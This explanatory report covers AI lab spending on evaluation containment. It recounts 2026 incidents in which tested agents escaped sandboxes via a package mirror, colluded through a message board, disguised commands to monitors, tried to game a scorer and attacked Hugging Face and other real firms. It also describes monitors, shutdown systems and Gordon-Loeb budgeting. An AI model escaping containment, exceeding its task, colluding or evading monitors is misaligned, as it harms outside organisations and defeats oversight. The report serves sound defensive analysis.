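# How much AI labs should spend on securing their evaluation infrastructure

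## What is evaluation infrastructure, and what does it mean to secure it?

Evaluation infrastructure is the machines, networks, shared services, credentials and monitoring that an AI lab or its contractor uses to test models. Labs test new models to find out what the models can do and what protections they will need. In some tests, labs ask a model to break into computers, so they run these tests in environments meant to keep the model from reaching anything outside. Several of these environments failed in 2026. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, described one of these failures in a technical report. In July, models it was testing got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, an uninvolved platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

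Containment covers the measures that keep a model under test from affecting anything outside the test, and that detect and stop it if it does. A lab could always add more containment, but doing so takes engineers and computing power, slows research and can make a test less informative, so the lab has to stop at some point.

### Capability evaluations

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. Evaluators give the model tasks whose results they can check, and count the successes. ExploitGym, the evaluation behind the July incident, has 898 tasks. In each one, the model has to exploit a software flaw and show that it has done so by retrieving a hidden answer called a flag. The tasks are very hard. OpenAI noted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that none of its models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of them before the incident, and that some may have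 no known solution.

Successes are much better evidence of a system's capabilities than failures are. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats successes as a lower bound, because a system that has completed a task can do at least that much. A system that fails may lack the skill, but it may also have lacked time or tools, or have refused to try.

Labs use evaluation results to decide how carefully to handle a model. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the company does not release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, even for a model it never plans to release. In September 2026, OpenAI classified the model Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the first model to reach that level.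 According to *Path to Astra*, the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. If the tests had understated Astra's skill, OpenAI would have applied weaker protections.

### Testing with the safeguards off

Models released to customers normally have safeguards. They are trained to refuse dangerous requests, and separate programs called classifiers detect and block those requests. If evaluators ask such a model to write an attack, it may refuse, which doesn't show whether it could have written one. Labs therefore run reduced-safeguard tests, with refusals or filters switched off, to measure the most a model can do. OpenAI ran ExploitGym without its usual classifiers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the labs' models, does much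 the same. Its *Incident Report*, published after AISI had a failure of its own in 2026, describes "deliberately permissive conditions", with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled.

Labs also often run these tests when a model is at its most capable and least restrained. OpenAI let some models reason far more in these tests than its products allow, because models solve more problems when they work longer. Models in development also may not have finished their safety training, as OpenAI pointed out in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

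"Safeguards off" covers different kinds of protection, though. A classifier that blocks the model's answer spoils the measurement, but a monitor that reads what the model is doing and alerts staff doesn't affect the score. OpenAI's July tests had neither. Monitoring would have improved containment in those tests without making them less realistic. The company has since concluded that its current monitors of the models' written reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, and it now requires them in every tool-using evaluation of its stronger models.

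The standing instructions that come with a released model are a harder case. OpenAI found that its production instructions and software could cut a model's propensity to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But an attacker who controlled the model would remove those instructions, so evaluators who want to know what the attacker could achieve have a reason to remove them too.

### Tools, packages and the internet

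Human hackers write and run programs, read documentation and install other people's software, so a test of a model's hacking skill has to let it do similar things. OpenAI's environment could give an agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps) a command line, the programming language Python, a browser and the ability to install packages, which are ready-made pieces of software that programmers download instead of writing their own. Without the right package, a model can fail a task for reasons unrelated to its hacking skill.

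Packages normally come from public sites on the internet. OpenAI avoided that connection by using a product called Artifactory to run a package mirror, an internal service that fetches packages and passes them on. Some tests could also use a web cache, which fetched internet content under central rules. AISI gave its agents access to the open internet, which it described as "mirroring the tools an attacker would have" in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). According to Out-Law, a legal news service, AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they were prohibited from doing there.

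People disagree about how much of this access the tests needed. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told the news site The Stack that the sandboxed agents' access to a caching proxy was "entirely unnecessary". Later events partly support his view. In October 2026, OpenAI said it would stop giving its most capable models internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). AISI tightened its internet controls and then resumed most of its evaluations. Evidently, much of the work can continue without an open connection. It is less clear whether an offline test captures everything an attacker with a live connection could do.

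### The parts of an evaluation environment

The sandbox is an isolated virtual computer that carries out the model's actions. If the model deletes files or runs a destructive program, it damages a machine that the lab can throw away. Some sandboxes are stronger than others. OpenAI's research environment used containers, which share the core of the host machine's operating system. The company now requires virtual machines for high-risk code. These have their own operating systems, which leaves the model fewer ways to reach the host. Even if a model can't escape its sandbox, it may still learn things from inside it that the lab meant to hide. In April 2026, AISI described an experiment with an agent in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent worked out that it was running at AISI, identified one of the people operating it, and worked out when some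 of the institute's research had taken place.

The network boundary around the sandbox is the set of rules that determines which addresses the sandbox can contact. These rules guard against uncontrolled outbound traffic and help staff trace a connection back to the run that made it. OpenAI now enforces them both at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster of machines, so that a model that gets past one layer must still get past the other.

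Shared services such as the package mirror and the web cache mean the sandbox doesn't need its own internet connection. But because these services fetch things from the internet on request, they can also give a model a way out of the sandbox. In July, OpenAI's models had no direct internet access, but they exploited flaws in the mirror to make it send requests for them.

Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens a program uses to identify itself to a service. Narrowly scoped credentials limit the damage a model can do with a service it can reach. OpenAI had given many of its runs the same credential for the mirror, and agents that were supposed to work separately used it to leave each other messages.

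Logs do not prevent incidents by themselves, but staff need them to work out what a model did and whom to warn. They should be stored where the model cannot change or delete them. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs, although none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors see.

Monitors read logs, network traffic or the model's reasoning during the test and raise an alarm when they find something suspicious. They are the main protection against flaws that nobody knew about when building the other layers. In the system OpenAI described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), detectors first inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or word fragment), then pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more computing power.

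After an alert, someone has to decide whether to stop the run. In late June, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Once someone decides to stop a model, OpenAI's *Control Room*, a central system for tracking and stopping research workloads, halts the model's output within 35 seconds. It also halts output if Control Room itself goes down. *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that work pauses automatically if a research model reaches the internet. Extending automatic pauses to vaguer signals would save more time but interrupt more legitimate research.

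### Containment, theft and misuse

Containment is easy to confuse with two other security problems, the theft of model weights and misuse. The weights are the numbers learned in training that make up the model, and anyone who copies them can run it without the lab's filters. OpenAI's 2024 post *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* dealt with theft, among other problems. Misuse happens when a customer uses a released model to cause harm. GovAI's August 2026 research report *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* covers five practices for countering it, including filtering training data, monitoring, and controlling who gets access.

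In a containment failure, the attack starts on a machine that the lab has given the model, and no human has to intend it. A thief usually has to break in from outside, while a misuser has access as a customer. Money spent on preventing theft and misuse may therefore do little to prevent containment failures. Reduced-safeguard tests remove misuse filters, and a firewall that keeps outsiders out may still allow outgoing traffic. Some defenses do overlap. Blocking outgoing traffic also makes it harder to steal the model's weights, so a lab that attributes the whole expense to containment will overstate what containment costs.

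OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* similarly assigns containment to the research stage, close monitoring to use by employees, and protection against misuse to public release. The budget for evaluation infrastructure belongs to the research stage, which used to seem the least risky. But by October 2026 AISI was warning, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, that risks were "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself".

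### What counts as spending

Part of the expense appears in a lab's accounts. Engineers must build the barriers and keep testing them. AISI committed several teams to its rebuild, with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Stronger sandboxes and separate networks require hardware, and monitors require computing power. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored.

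Delay is harder to account for. It counts as spending on containment when a lab gives up time in advance to make a test safe, but as part of the damage when the lab loses time because a model has already escaped. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks that summer while it strengthened its research environments, and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold for longer. It gave two reasons for the slowdown, the Hugging Face incident and early signs of Astra's abilities, so the two weeks were partly damage and partly spending on containment.

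Tighter containment can also make tests less realistic, and this harm does not appear in a lab's spending. If a lab takes away tools that a real attacker would have, the model may perform worse in the test than it would for the attacker. The lab may then classify the model as less dangerous than it is and release it with too little protection. In that case, tighter security has reduced one risk but increased another, and the lab should count the added risk when it decides how much to spend on containment.

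### How far a budget should go

Economists weigh these costs against the benefit using expected loss, which is the probability of a bad event multiplied by the loss if it happens. Suppose a bicycle is worth $1,000 and thieves in its town steal 10% of unlocked bicycles each year. If the owner leaves it unlocked, the expected loss is $100 a year. A lock that costs $20 a year lowers the chance of theft to 4% and the expected loss to $40, so it prevents $60 of loss for $20. A second lock at the same price lowers the chance only to 3%, so it prevents another $10 of loss for $20.

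The owner should buy only the first lock, because the second costs more than the expected loss it would prevent. Looking only at totals would hide this, since the two locks together cost $40 and prevent $70 of expected loss. A budget should grow until the next dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss, and then stop, even though some risk remains. The owner who follows this rule still has a four per cent chance of losing the bicycle each year.

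The Gordon-Loeb model, the standard economic treatment of security budgets, recommends spending more only while each extra dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected loss. A cyclist deciding whether to buy a second lock can use the same rule. A lab might be considering a second network barrier or more computing power for monitors, and it should count any delay and lost realism against them. The rule is easier for the cyclist to apply, because police records give a fair idea of how often bicycles are stolen, while labs have only a short history of escapes to go on. The cyclist also bears the whole loss, whereas much of the damage from a model that breaks out of a test can fall on people outside the lab.

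## How have evaluation environments failed so far?

Most of the known failures happened in three places between April and July 2026. Models broke out of OpenAI's research environment, reached the internet from supposedly offline tests at a contractor called Irregular, and misused an open connection in AISI's cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack. A simple check beforehand would have prevented some of these failures. In others, models got past a sandbox that OpenAI had tested and trusted.

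### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The trouble at OpenAI began in training. On May 8, according to OpenAI's later reconstruction, it accidentally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which required online files when the agent had no internet access. The agent tried and failed to fetch the files through the package mirror, but left a file there. Four days later, another agent left a note on the mirror asking for a file it lacked. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the mirror as a message board. By May 26, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the mirror, partly by using information from these notes.

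Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and noticed some of the disallowed internet access. This was more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. But the leaders who handled the first security incident in July still didn't know that the board existed or why it mattered.

On June 26, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator rights over the mirror. The scanning alert came the next day, and on-call staff decided not to act on it. The agents carried on for another week, until their traffic crashed the mirror late on July 4. While repairing it, staff discovered that intruders had administrator access. They took the mirror offline, blocked the flaws they knew about, revoked the shared credential and built a new mirror. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on July 7, and within about a day agents were back on the internet through other flaws that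 nobody had known about.

This time the agents went much further. On July 9, one of them took over a customer's test application on Modal, a cloud computing service, and agents later launched attacks from the application. The next day, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and shared them on the board. Between July 11 and 13, agents combined stolen credentials with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run their own programs on 41 of its servers, download four private code repositories and collect credentials for its databases, cloud accounts and internal messaging. They went from one server to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

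Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its security team stopped it and pieced together more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). When Hugging Face published a notice on July 16, it did not know whose model had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

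OpenAI's own alert came on July 19, eight days after the break-in began, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual use of the mirror's credentials. By then agents were attacking OpenAI's internal network again. In the roughly five and a half hours between the alert and the first shutdowns, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI connected the two incidents on July 20 and announced its involvement on July 21. A week later, OpenAI (2026) updated the announcement to say that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, and that models had accessed a few more accounts during other evaluations.

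The design of the test contributed to the escape. OpenAI found that the 198 tasks none of its models had ever solved made up 22% of ExploitGym, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with hopeless tasks rarely gave up, and the longer OpenAI let them reason, the more likely they were to search their surroundings and join the board.

### The outside review of the OpenAI incident

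OpenAI let outsiders examine part of the incident. Two staff members from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that, of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, roughly 1,200 used the message board. About 700 of those 1,200 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

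The reviewers concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. OpenAI had first said the models wanted to steal test solutions from Hugging Face's database. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had found a way to calculate the flag for any task. But they had also read the paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would reject a flag obtained the wrong way, so they looked for clues about how to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include the check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Anyone planning the test's security would have found it hard to foresee an attack with that motive.

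OpenAI found no successful tampering with the logs that monitors read, but METR's reviewers found that agents had disguised one command as another in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. Even a few disguised commands are a reason to monitor network traffic separately rather than rely on a monitor that reads only the transcript.

METR's review was narrow. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives its period as July 7 to 13. METR puts the formal start at June 26, but almost every transcript it read dated from July 7 or later. The review excluded the escapes during training in May and OpenAI's own investigation, so it doesn't test OpenAI's account of the warnings the company missed. Those warnings matter a great deal for judging whether more spending was necessary.

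### Irregular, a contractor to four labs

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reviewed the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 runs, a Claude model reached the internet and broke into a real organization's systems. The six runs affected three organizations, and Anthropic counts one incident for each. All three incidents arose inside Irregular's test environment or while a model was interacting with it.

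Irregular tests models for the labs before release. Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded it in 2023 as Pattern Labs, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. In the tests that went wrong, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither noticed it at the time.

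The most serious incident involved the model Opus 4.7. Its target was a fictional company whose name matched a real internet domain. In four runs, the model failed to reach the simulated company, found the real one and broke in. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In each run, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but continued.

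In another incident, the model Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and the model used credentials from that machine to get further into the company's systems. In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the company as real.

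The earliest of these runs took place in April, but Anthropic did not identify the incidents until July 24. It initially reached two of the affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic informed Irregular on July 27, and two days later Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had done something similar. OpenAI (2026) announced on August 4 that a model had exploited a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target. The model also found and used credentials for operating the site.

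Meta confirmed a similar case that week. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that gave the model internet access. An Irregular spokesperson called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. The model, Muse Spark 1.1, changed the other company's internal systems, according to Mann's sources in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*.

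Google's case was among the earlier ones but the last to become public. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini model broke into three companies. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) dates the break-ins to May. Google learned of them at the end of July and decided that it did not need to tell the public, then confirmed them in September. A press report quoted by the software developer Willison (2026) names Irregular as the company running the test. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. Google said the model stopped each time once it determined that the company was real.

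Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to one scenario, in which a model helps a malicious employee access a company's production database. Irregular normally checks that a fictional company's name is not already in use, but here it overlooked a little-known domain. This explanation fits OpenAI's case and the Opus 4.7 incident, but not Anthropic's other two incidents, which came from different scenarios.

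Anthropic values independent assessment by outside testers and says they offer a wider range of environments than it could build alone. But because four labs relied on the same firm, Irregular, its mistakes affected all of them. Anyone estimating how often tests go wrong should therefore not count the labs' disclosures as four independent failures. A budget that covers only a lab's own machines also leaves a gap, because more spending on Anthropic's internal network would not have taken Irregular's machines offline.

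The tight schedule may have made errors more likely. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours for an evaluation that involves thousands of simulations or more. Globes reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have still kept working with the company.

### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI deliberately gave its agents open internet access without telling them what was off limits, so no model had to escape. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

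In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being alert.

Separate runs also affected each other, much as they had at OpenAI. AISI was testing the agents separately, but an open internet connection let them cooperate. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, inviting other agents to work with it and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, picked up a GitHub access token that another lab's model had exposed.

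The unsanctioned actions took place between July 25 and 28. On the morning of July 28, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

The challenge was hard, and errors in the task description sometimes made it look impossible. In some runs, agents wrongly concluded that no solution existed within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in runs where they had all the instructions they needed, so correcting the description would not have prevented all of the rule-breaking.

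### How long the failures went unnoticed

The cases with known dates differ widely in how long the tester took to notice.

| Test environment | First known break-in or unsanctioned action | Lab or tester noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular, with Anthropic's models | April | July 24 | About three months |
| Irregular, with Google's model | May | End of July | Two to three months |
| OpenAI, attack on Hugging Face | July 11 | July 19 | Eight days |
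| AISI | July 25 | July 28 | About three days |

The row for OpenAI understates the delay because it starts with the break-in at Hugging Face. Staff had already seen agents on the internet in late May, almost eight weeks before OpenAI grasped what was happening.

Once people understood the problem, they acted within hours. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. Nearly all the delay came before anyone recognized an incident, which suggests labs had more to gain from better detection than from faster shutdowns. But shutdown speed still matters when a model works this quickly. Even a response within hours was too slow to keep agents out of OpenAI's research cluster on July 19.

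### Cheap errors and costly failures

Irregular's failures were cheap to prevent. Before a test that is supposed to be offline, someone can try to open a website from the test machine. They can also look up the fictional company's name, and do so again before later runs because people keep registering new domains. Anthropic concluded that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the problem.

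Irregular points out that hacking tests are hard to monitor. Ordinary monitoring tools flag much of what the model is supposed to do, and the harmful actions tended to come late, often hundreds of steps into a run. This makes monitoring difficult in a test like AISI's, where an agent has legitimate reasons to go online. In a test that should be offline, however, any outside connection is an error, whatever the model does with it. According to Globes, experts interviewed by CNBC said monitoring could have detected the connection in time to stop the experiment.

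Correcting unclear scope also costs almost nothing, but the correction is less dependable. AISI could have told its agents how they were allowed to use the internet, and Anthropic could have listed the systems that Claude was allowed to attack. Some models would probably have complied, but others might not have. Opus 4.7 kept going after it recognized a real target, and some of OpenAI's agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably outside their task, then attacked it. Clear instructions are still worth giving, but they can't replace a barrier.

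Some of OpenAI's errors would have been cheap to avoid, and others would have been expensive. Acting on the June 27 alert would only have interrupted a test, but it might not have protected Hugging Face. OpenAI repaired the flaws it knew about on July 5, and agents found new ones soon after the tests resumed. Had staff stopped the run in June, they might have made the same repairs and restarted a week earlier. To make a better decision, they needed to know that agents had been finding ways onto the internet since May. Some of their colleagues already knew this and could have told them with little effort.

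The escape in July was harder to prevent. The agents used flaws in the mirror software that even its maker, JFrog, did not know about, so OpenAI could not have fixed them by installing updates. It needed another barrier behind the mirror, or monitors able to recognize what the agents were doing. Both require engineers, computing power or some loss of convenience in testing. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of models in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in the tests that failed. Extending this monitoring to those tests would have cost much less than inventing a new tool.

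Most of the cases, including those at all four of Irregular's customers, came from errors that were cheap to prevent. Only the deepest known intrusion, at Hugging Face, called for expensive controls. A lab can therefore prevent many ordinary failures by spending a little at first, but has to spend much more to guard against a model that finds new flaws. Irregular believes that better use of existing safeguards would prevent most incidents like its own today, but expects that this may change as models become stronger.

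### What the known cases leave out

The record contains only failures that someone detected and then disclosed. Anthropic found its three incidents because it searched for them after OpenAI's announcement. A lab with no reported incidents may have contained its models well, or it may have searched its logs less thoroughly. The cluster of disclosures in July and August reflects when labs started looking more than when tests became dangerous.

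Disclosure depends partly on the labs' judgment, as Google's initial decision to stay silent shows. METR's outside reviewers knew that a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting reviewers in future, and this influenced their decisions about drafting and redactions, although they stand by their conclusions. Their data was also missing a small share of the agents' communication, and there was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

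For most of the cases, nobody outside the labs knows how many test runs there were in total. METR gives only a rough figure for OpenAI, and Irregular reports incidents in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. The two exact counts are far apart. Anthropic found break-ins in about one of every 23,500 runs, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in one of every 12. The gap is partly because AISI included failed attempts, while Anthropic counted only successful break-ins. The tests probably also contributed, since AISI gave its agents a very hard task and an open connection. A lab that used either figure as its own probability of a breach could be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

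## How does the standard economic model set a security budget?

Most economic research on security budgets starts from a model by Gordon and Loeb (2002). In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, they asked how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list or a website. They noted that the same reasoning could help protect other assets, and a lab can apply it to a test environment with few changes.

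### What goes into the calculation

The firm already has some security and is deciding how much more to buy. Without further spending, an attack succeeds with probability v, called the vulnerability. A successful attack costs the firm L, so the expected loss is vL. If the firm spends an extra z, the probability falls to S(z, v), called the breach probability function.

Gordon and Loeb's L already includes the chance of an attack. For a lab, that is the chance that an AI model tries to escape its test, and v is the chance that an attempt succeeds. A lab can instead include both chances in v, and the expected loss is the same as long as it counts each chance only once.

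The two economists made a few assumptions about S. Spending nothing leaves the probability at v, and a system that nobody can breach stays that way. Each extra dollar lowers the probability, but by less than the dollar before it. Enough spending can bring the probability as close to zero as the firm likes, though never all the way. The firm then chooses z to make its net benefit as large as possible:

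Net benefit = [v − S(z, v)]·L − z

The part in brackets is the fall in probability. Multiplying it by L gives the expected loss the firm prevents, and subtracting z accounts for what the firm spent. The best z follows the same rule as in the bicycle lock example. If even the first dollar prevents less than a dollar of expected loss, the firm should spend nothing extra.

### Two formulas for the breach probability

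To get an actual budget, one needs a formula for S. Gordon and Loeb worked with two. In both, α is a positive number that measures how much a dollar of security achieves, and z∗ is the best amount to spend. The first class also has a second measure of productivity, β, which is at least 1:

S = v/(αz + 1)^β

z∗ = [(αβvL)^(1/(β+1)) − 1]/α

In the second class, extra spending raises the vulnerability to a higher power, which makes it smaller because v is less than 1. Here ln is the natural logarithm:

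S = v^(αz+1)

z∗ = ln[1/(−αvL·ln v)]/(α·ln v)

If either formula gives a negative number, the firm should spend nothing. Gordon and Loeb illustrated the first class with a loss of $400,000, α = 0.00001 and β = 1. For a vulnerability of 50%, the firm should spend $41,421, which lowers the probability of a breach to about 35%. With the same loss, vulnerability and α, the second class gives a budget of about $47,100 and a breach probability of 36%. The two classes differ more for very vulnerable systems.

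### The exponential form

The second class becomes much easier to use if v stays fixed. Since v^(αz+1) is v multiplied by v^(αz), it can also take this form:

S = v·exp(−z/τ), with τ = 1/[α·ln(1/v)]

Here exp(x) means e^x, where e is about 2.718. The control cost scale τ is the amount of money that, when spent, cuts the probability of a breach to about 37% of its original level. Spending τ again cuts it to 37% of that, or about 14% of its original level. Each dollar removes the same fraction, 1/τ, of the remaining risk.

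The firm's total cost is the expected loss that remains plus the money it has spent, vL·exp(−z/τ) + z. Because the next dollar removes a fraction 1/τ of the remaining expected loss, it is worth spending as long as more than τ remains. The firm should therefore stop when vL·exp(−z/τ) = τ. Solving for z gives the budget:

z∗ = τ·ln(vL/τ) if vL is greater than τ, and zero otherwise

At the best budget, the remaining expected loss equals τ, regardless of how large the loss was to begin with. A firm with cheap and effective controls should accept less risk than a firm with expensive ones.

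### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a lab's test environment has an expected loss of $100 million a year and that τ is $10 million. The lab should spend $10 million × ln(10), or about $23 million, which leaves an expected loss of $10 million. If the lab started with a 50% chance of losing $200 million, this spending reduces the chance to 5%.

| Extra spending | Expected loss left | Total cost | Loss prevented by the next dollar |
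|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100 million | $100 million | $10.00 |
| $10 million | $36.8 million | $46.8 million | $3.68 |
| $20 million | $13.5 million | $33.5 million | $1.35 |
| $23 million | $10.0 million | $33.0 million | $1.00 |
| $30 million | $5.0 million | $35.0 million | $0.50 |
| $40 million | $1.8 million | $41.8 million | $0.18 |

The first $10 million of spending provides most of the benefit. Near the best budget, the total cost changes slowly, so a lab doesn't have to hit the figure exactly. Spending $7 million too much raises the total cost by about $2 million, while spending $7 million too little raises it by about $3 million. A lab that is unsure therefore loses less by overspending slightly than by underspending by the same amount.

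### The 37% rule

Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that the budget never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. To derive it from the exponential form, let k be the expected loss divided by τ. Dividing the budget by the expected loss then gives:

z∗/vL = ln(k)/k

This fraction is zero at k = 1, rises to a maximum of 1/e (about 36.8%) at k = e, and then falls. It is 23% at k = 10, as in the example, and less than 5% at k = 100.

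The 37% figure is a ceiling, and most firms should stay well below it. A firm reaches it only when τ is 37% of the expected loss. A lab facing a $100 million loss would then spend $37 million and still have an expected loss of $37 million, so its total cost would fall only from $100 million to $74 million. The budget is largest at this intermediate level of effectiveness because a lab needs fewer controls when they work better and does better to accept more risk when they work worse.

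The ceiling is even lower under the first class of functions, at 25% when β = 1 and approaching 37% only as β becomes very large.

Setting a budget by multiplying the expected loss by 0.37 would therefore be a mistake. The lab in the example would spend $37 million instead of $23 million, and its total cost would be about $6 million higher. The percentage applies to the expected loss, which is usually much smaller than the potential loss. For a 10% chance of losing $1 billion, the ceiling is $37 million. This ceiling limits only what the firm spends beyond its existing security.

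### Why the most vulnerable system may deserve less

Under the first class of functions, a firm should spend the most on the most vulnerable systems if the potential loss is the same for all of them. Under the second class, spending rises with vulnerability up to a point and then falls back to zero. In Gordon and Loeb's example with a $400,000 loss, a firm should spend nothing on systems with a vulnerability below about 10% or above about 70%. It should spend about $47,000 on a system with a 50% vulnerability and an expected loss of $200,000, but nothing on one with a 90% vulnerability and an expected loss of $360,000.

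This happens because τ rises steeply with v in the second class, from about $144,000 at 50% to $949,000 at 90%. The first dollar spent on the weaker system would prevent only 38 cents of loss. Gordon and Loeb gave the example of a firm trying to sell a business unit. So many people may already know about the sale that keeping it secret would cost more than the secrecy is worth.

A very vulnerable system may also need less money because it is cheap to protect. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide to the model, describes an imaginary manufacturer that sorts its databases by value and vulnerability, then buys protection in steps of $1 million. The guide assumes that spending works best where vulnerability is highest. A $100 million database with a 20% vulnerability gets $4 million, while one of the same value with an 80% vulnerability gets only $3 million. The first few million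 dollars remove nearly all the risk from the more vulnerable database, leaving less for a fourth million to prevent.

The second class of functions assumes that very vulnerable systems are expensive to protect, but whether they are is an empirical question. In *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson (2010) pointed out that under this class, if an attack on a system is certain to succeed, no amount of spending can reduce that risk. He doubted that any real threat behaves this way. A Japanese study had found that the second class fitted data on email viruses better than the first, but it compared only those two, and Willemson called the evidence "rather remote".

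Among the known failures, Irregular's accidental internet connection would have been cheap to prevent, but containing AISI's agents while leaving their connection open would have been much harder. A lab should therefore estimate τ separately for each environment instead of deriving it from v. If two environments have the same τ and potential loss, and τ doesn't depend on v, the exponential formula always sets a larger budget for the more vulnerable one.

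### How general the 37% rule is

Gordon and Loeb proved the rule for their two classes and left open whether it holds for every function that meets their assumptions. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) proved it for the much wider group of functions that are log-convex in spending. Log-convexity means that each extra dollar removes at most the same share of the remaining risk as the dollar before it. If the first million dollars removes 20% of the risk, the second can remove at most 20% of what is left. The exponential form is the borderline case, because the share stays constant.

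In the proof, R is the expected loss that remains at the best budget, z∗. The last dollar of that budget prevents one dollar of expected loss, which is a share 1/R of what is left. Under log-convexity, every earlier dollar removed at least that share of the loss remaining at that point, so the original expected loss, vL, must have been at least R·exp(z∗/R). Therefore z∗/vL is at most (z∗/R)·exp(−z∗/R). Since x·exp(−x) is never greater than 1/e, the budget can't be more than about 37% of the original expected loss. Baryshnikov's *IT Security Investment and Gordon-Loeb's 1/e Rule* (2012) proved the same result independently.

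Lelarge also gave a reason to expect this shape in practice. If protections work independently and a firm buys the ones with the best value first, each new purchase removes a smaller share of the risk per dollar. But the barriers around a test aren't fully independent. An AI model that can find unknown flaws in a package mirror is more likely than most models to get through the next barrier too. The second barrier then removes less risk than its designers hoped, so containment achieves less per dollar, but the rule still applies.

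The rule can fail when each additional dollar removes a larger share of the remaining risk than the one before. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, used the function S = v(1 − z/b)^k, where b is the price of complete security. This function has that property, so it isn't log-convex. With k just above 2, the best budget can come close to 50% of the expected loss. Risk reaches zero in this function, but Willemson showed that changing its tail so that some risk remains would satisfy all of Gordon and Loeb's assumptions without lowering the budget.

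He then dropped the technical requirement that the second derivative of S be continuous, and found cases where the budget comes close to 100% of the expected loss. This could happen if $99 million buys complete safety from an expected loss of $100 million and each dollar removes the same amount of risk. Each dollar then prevents slightly more than a dollar of loss, so the firm should spend the whole $99 million.

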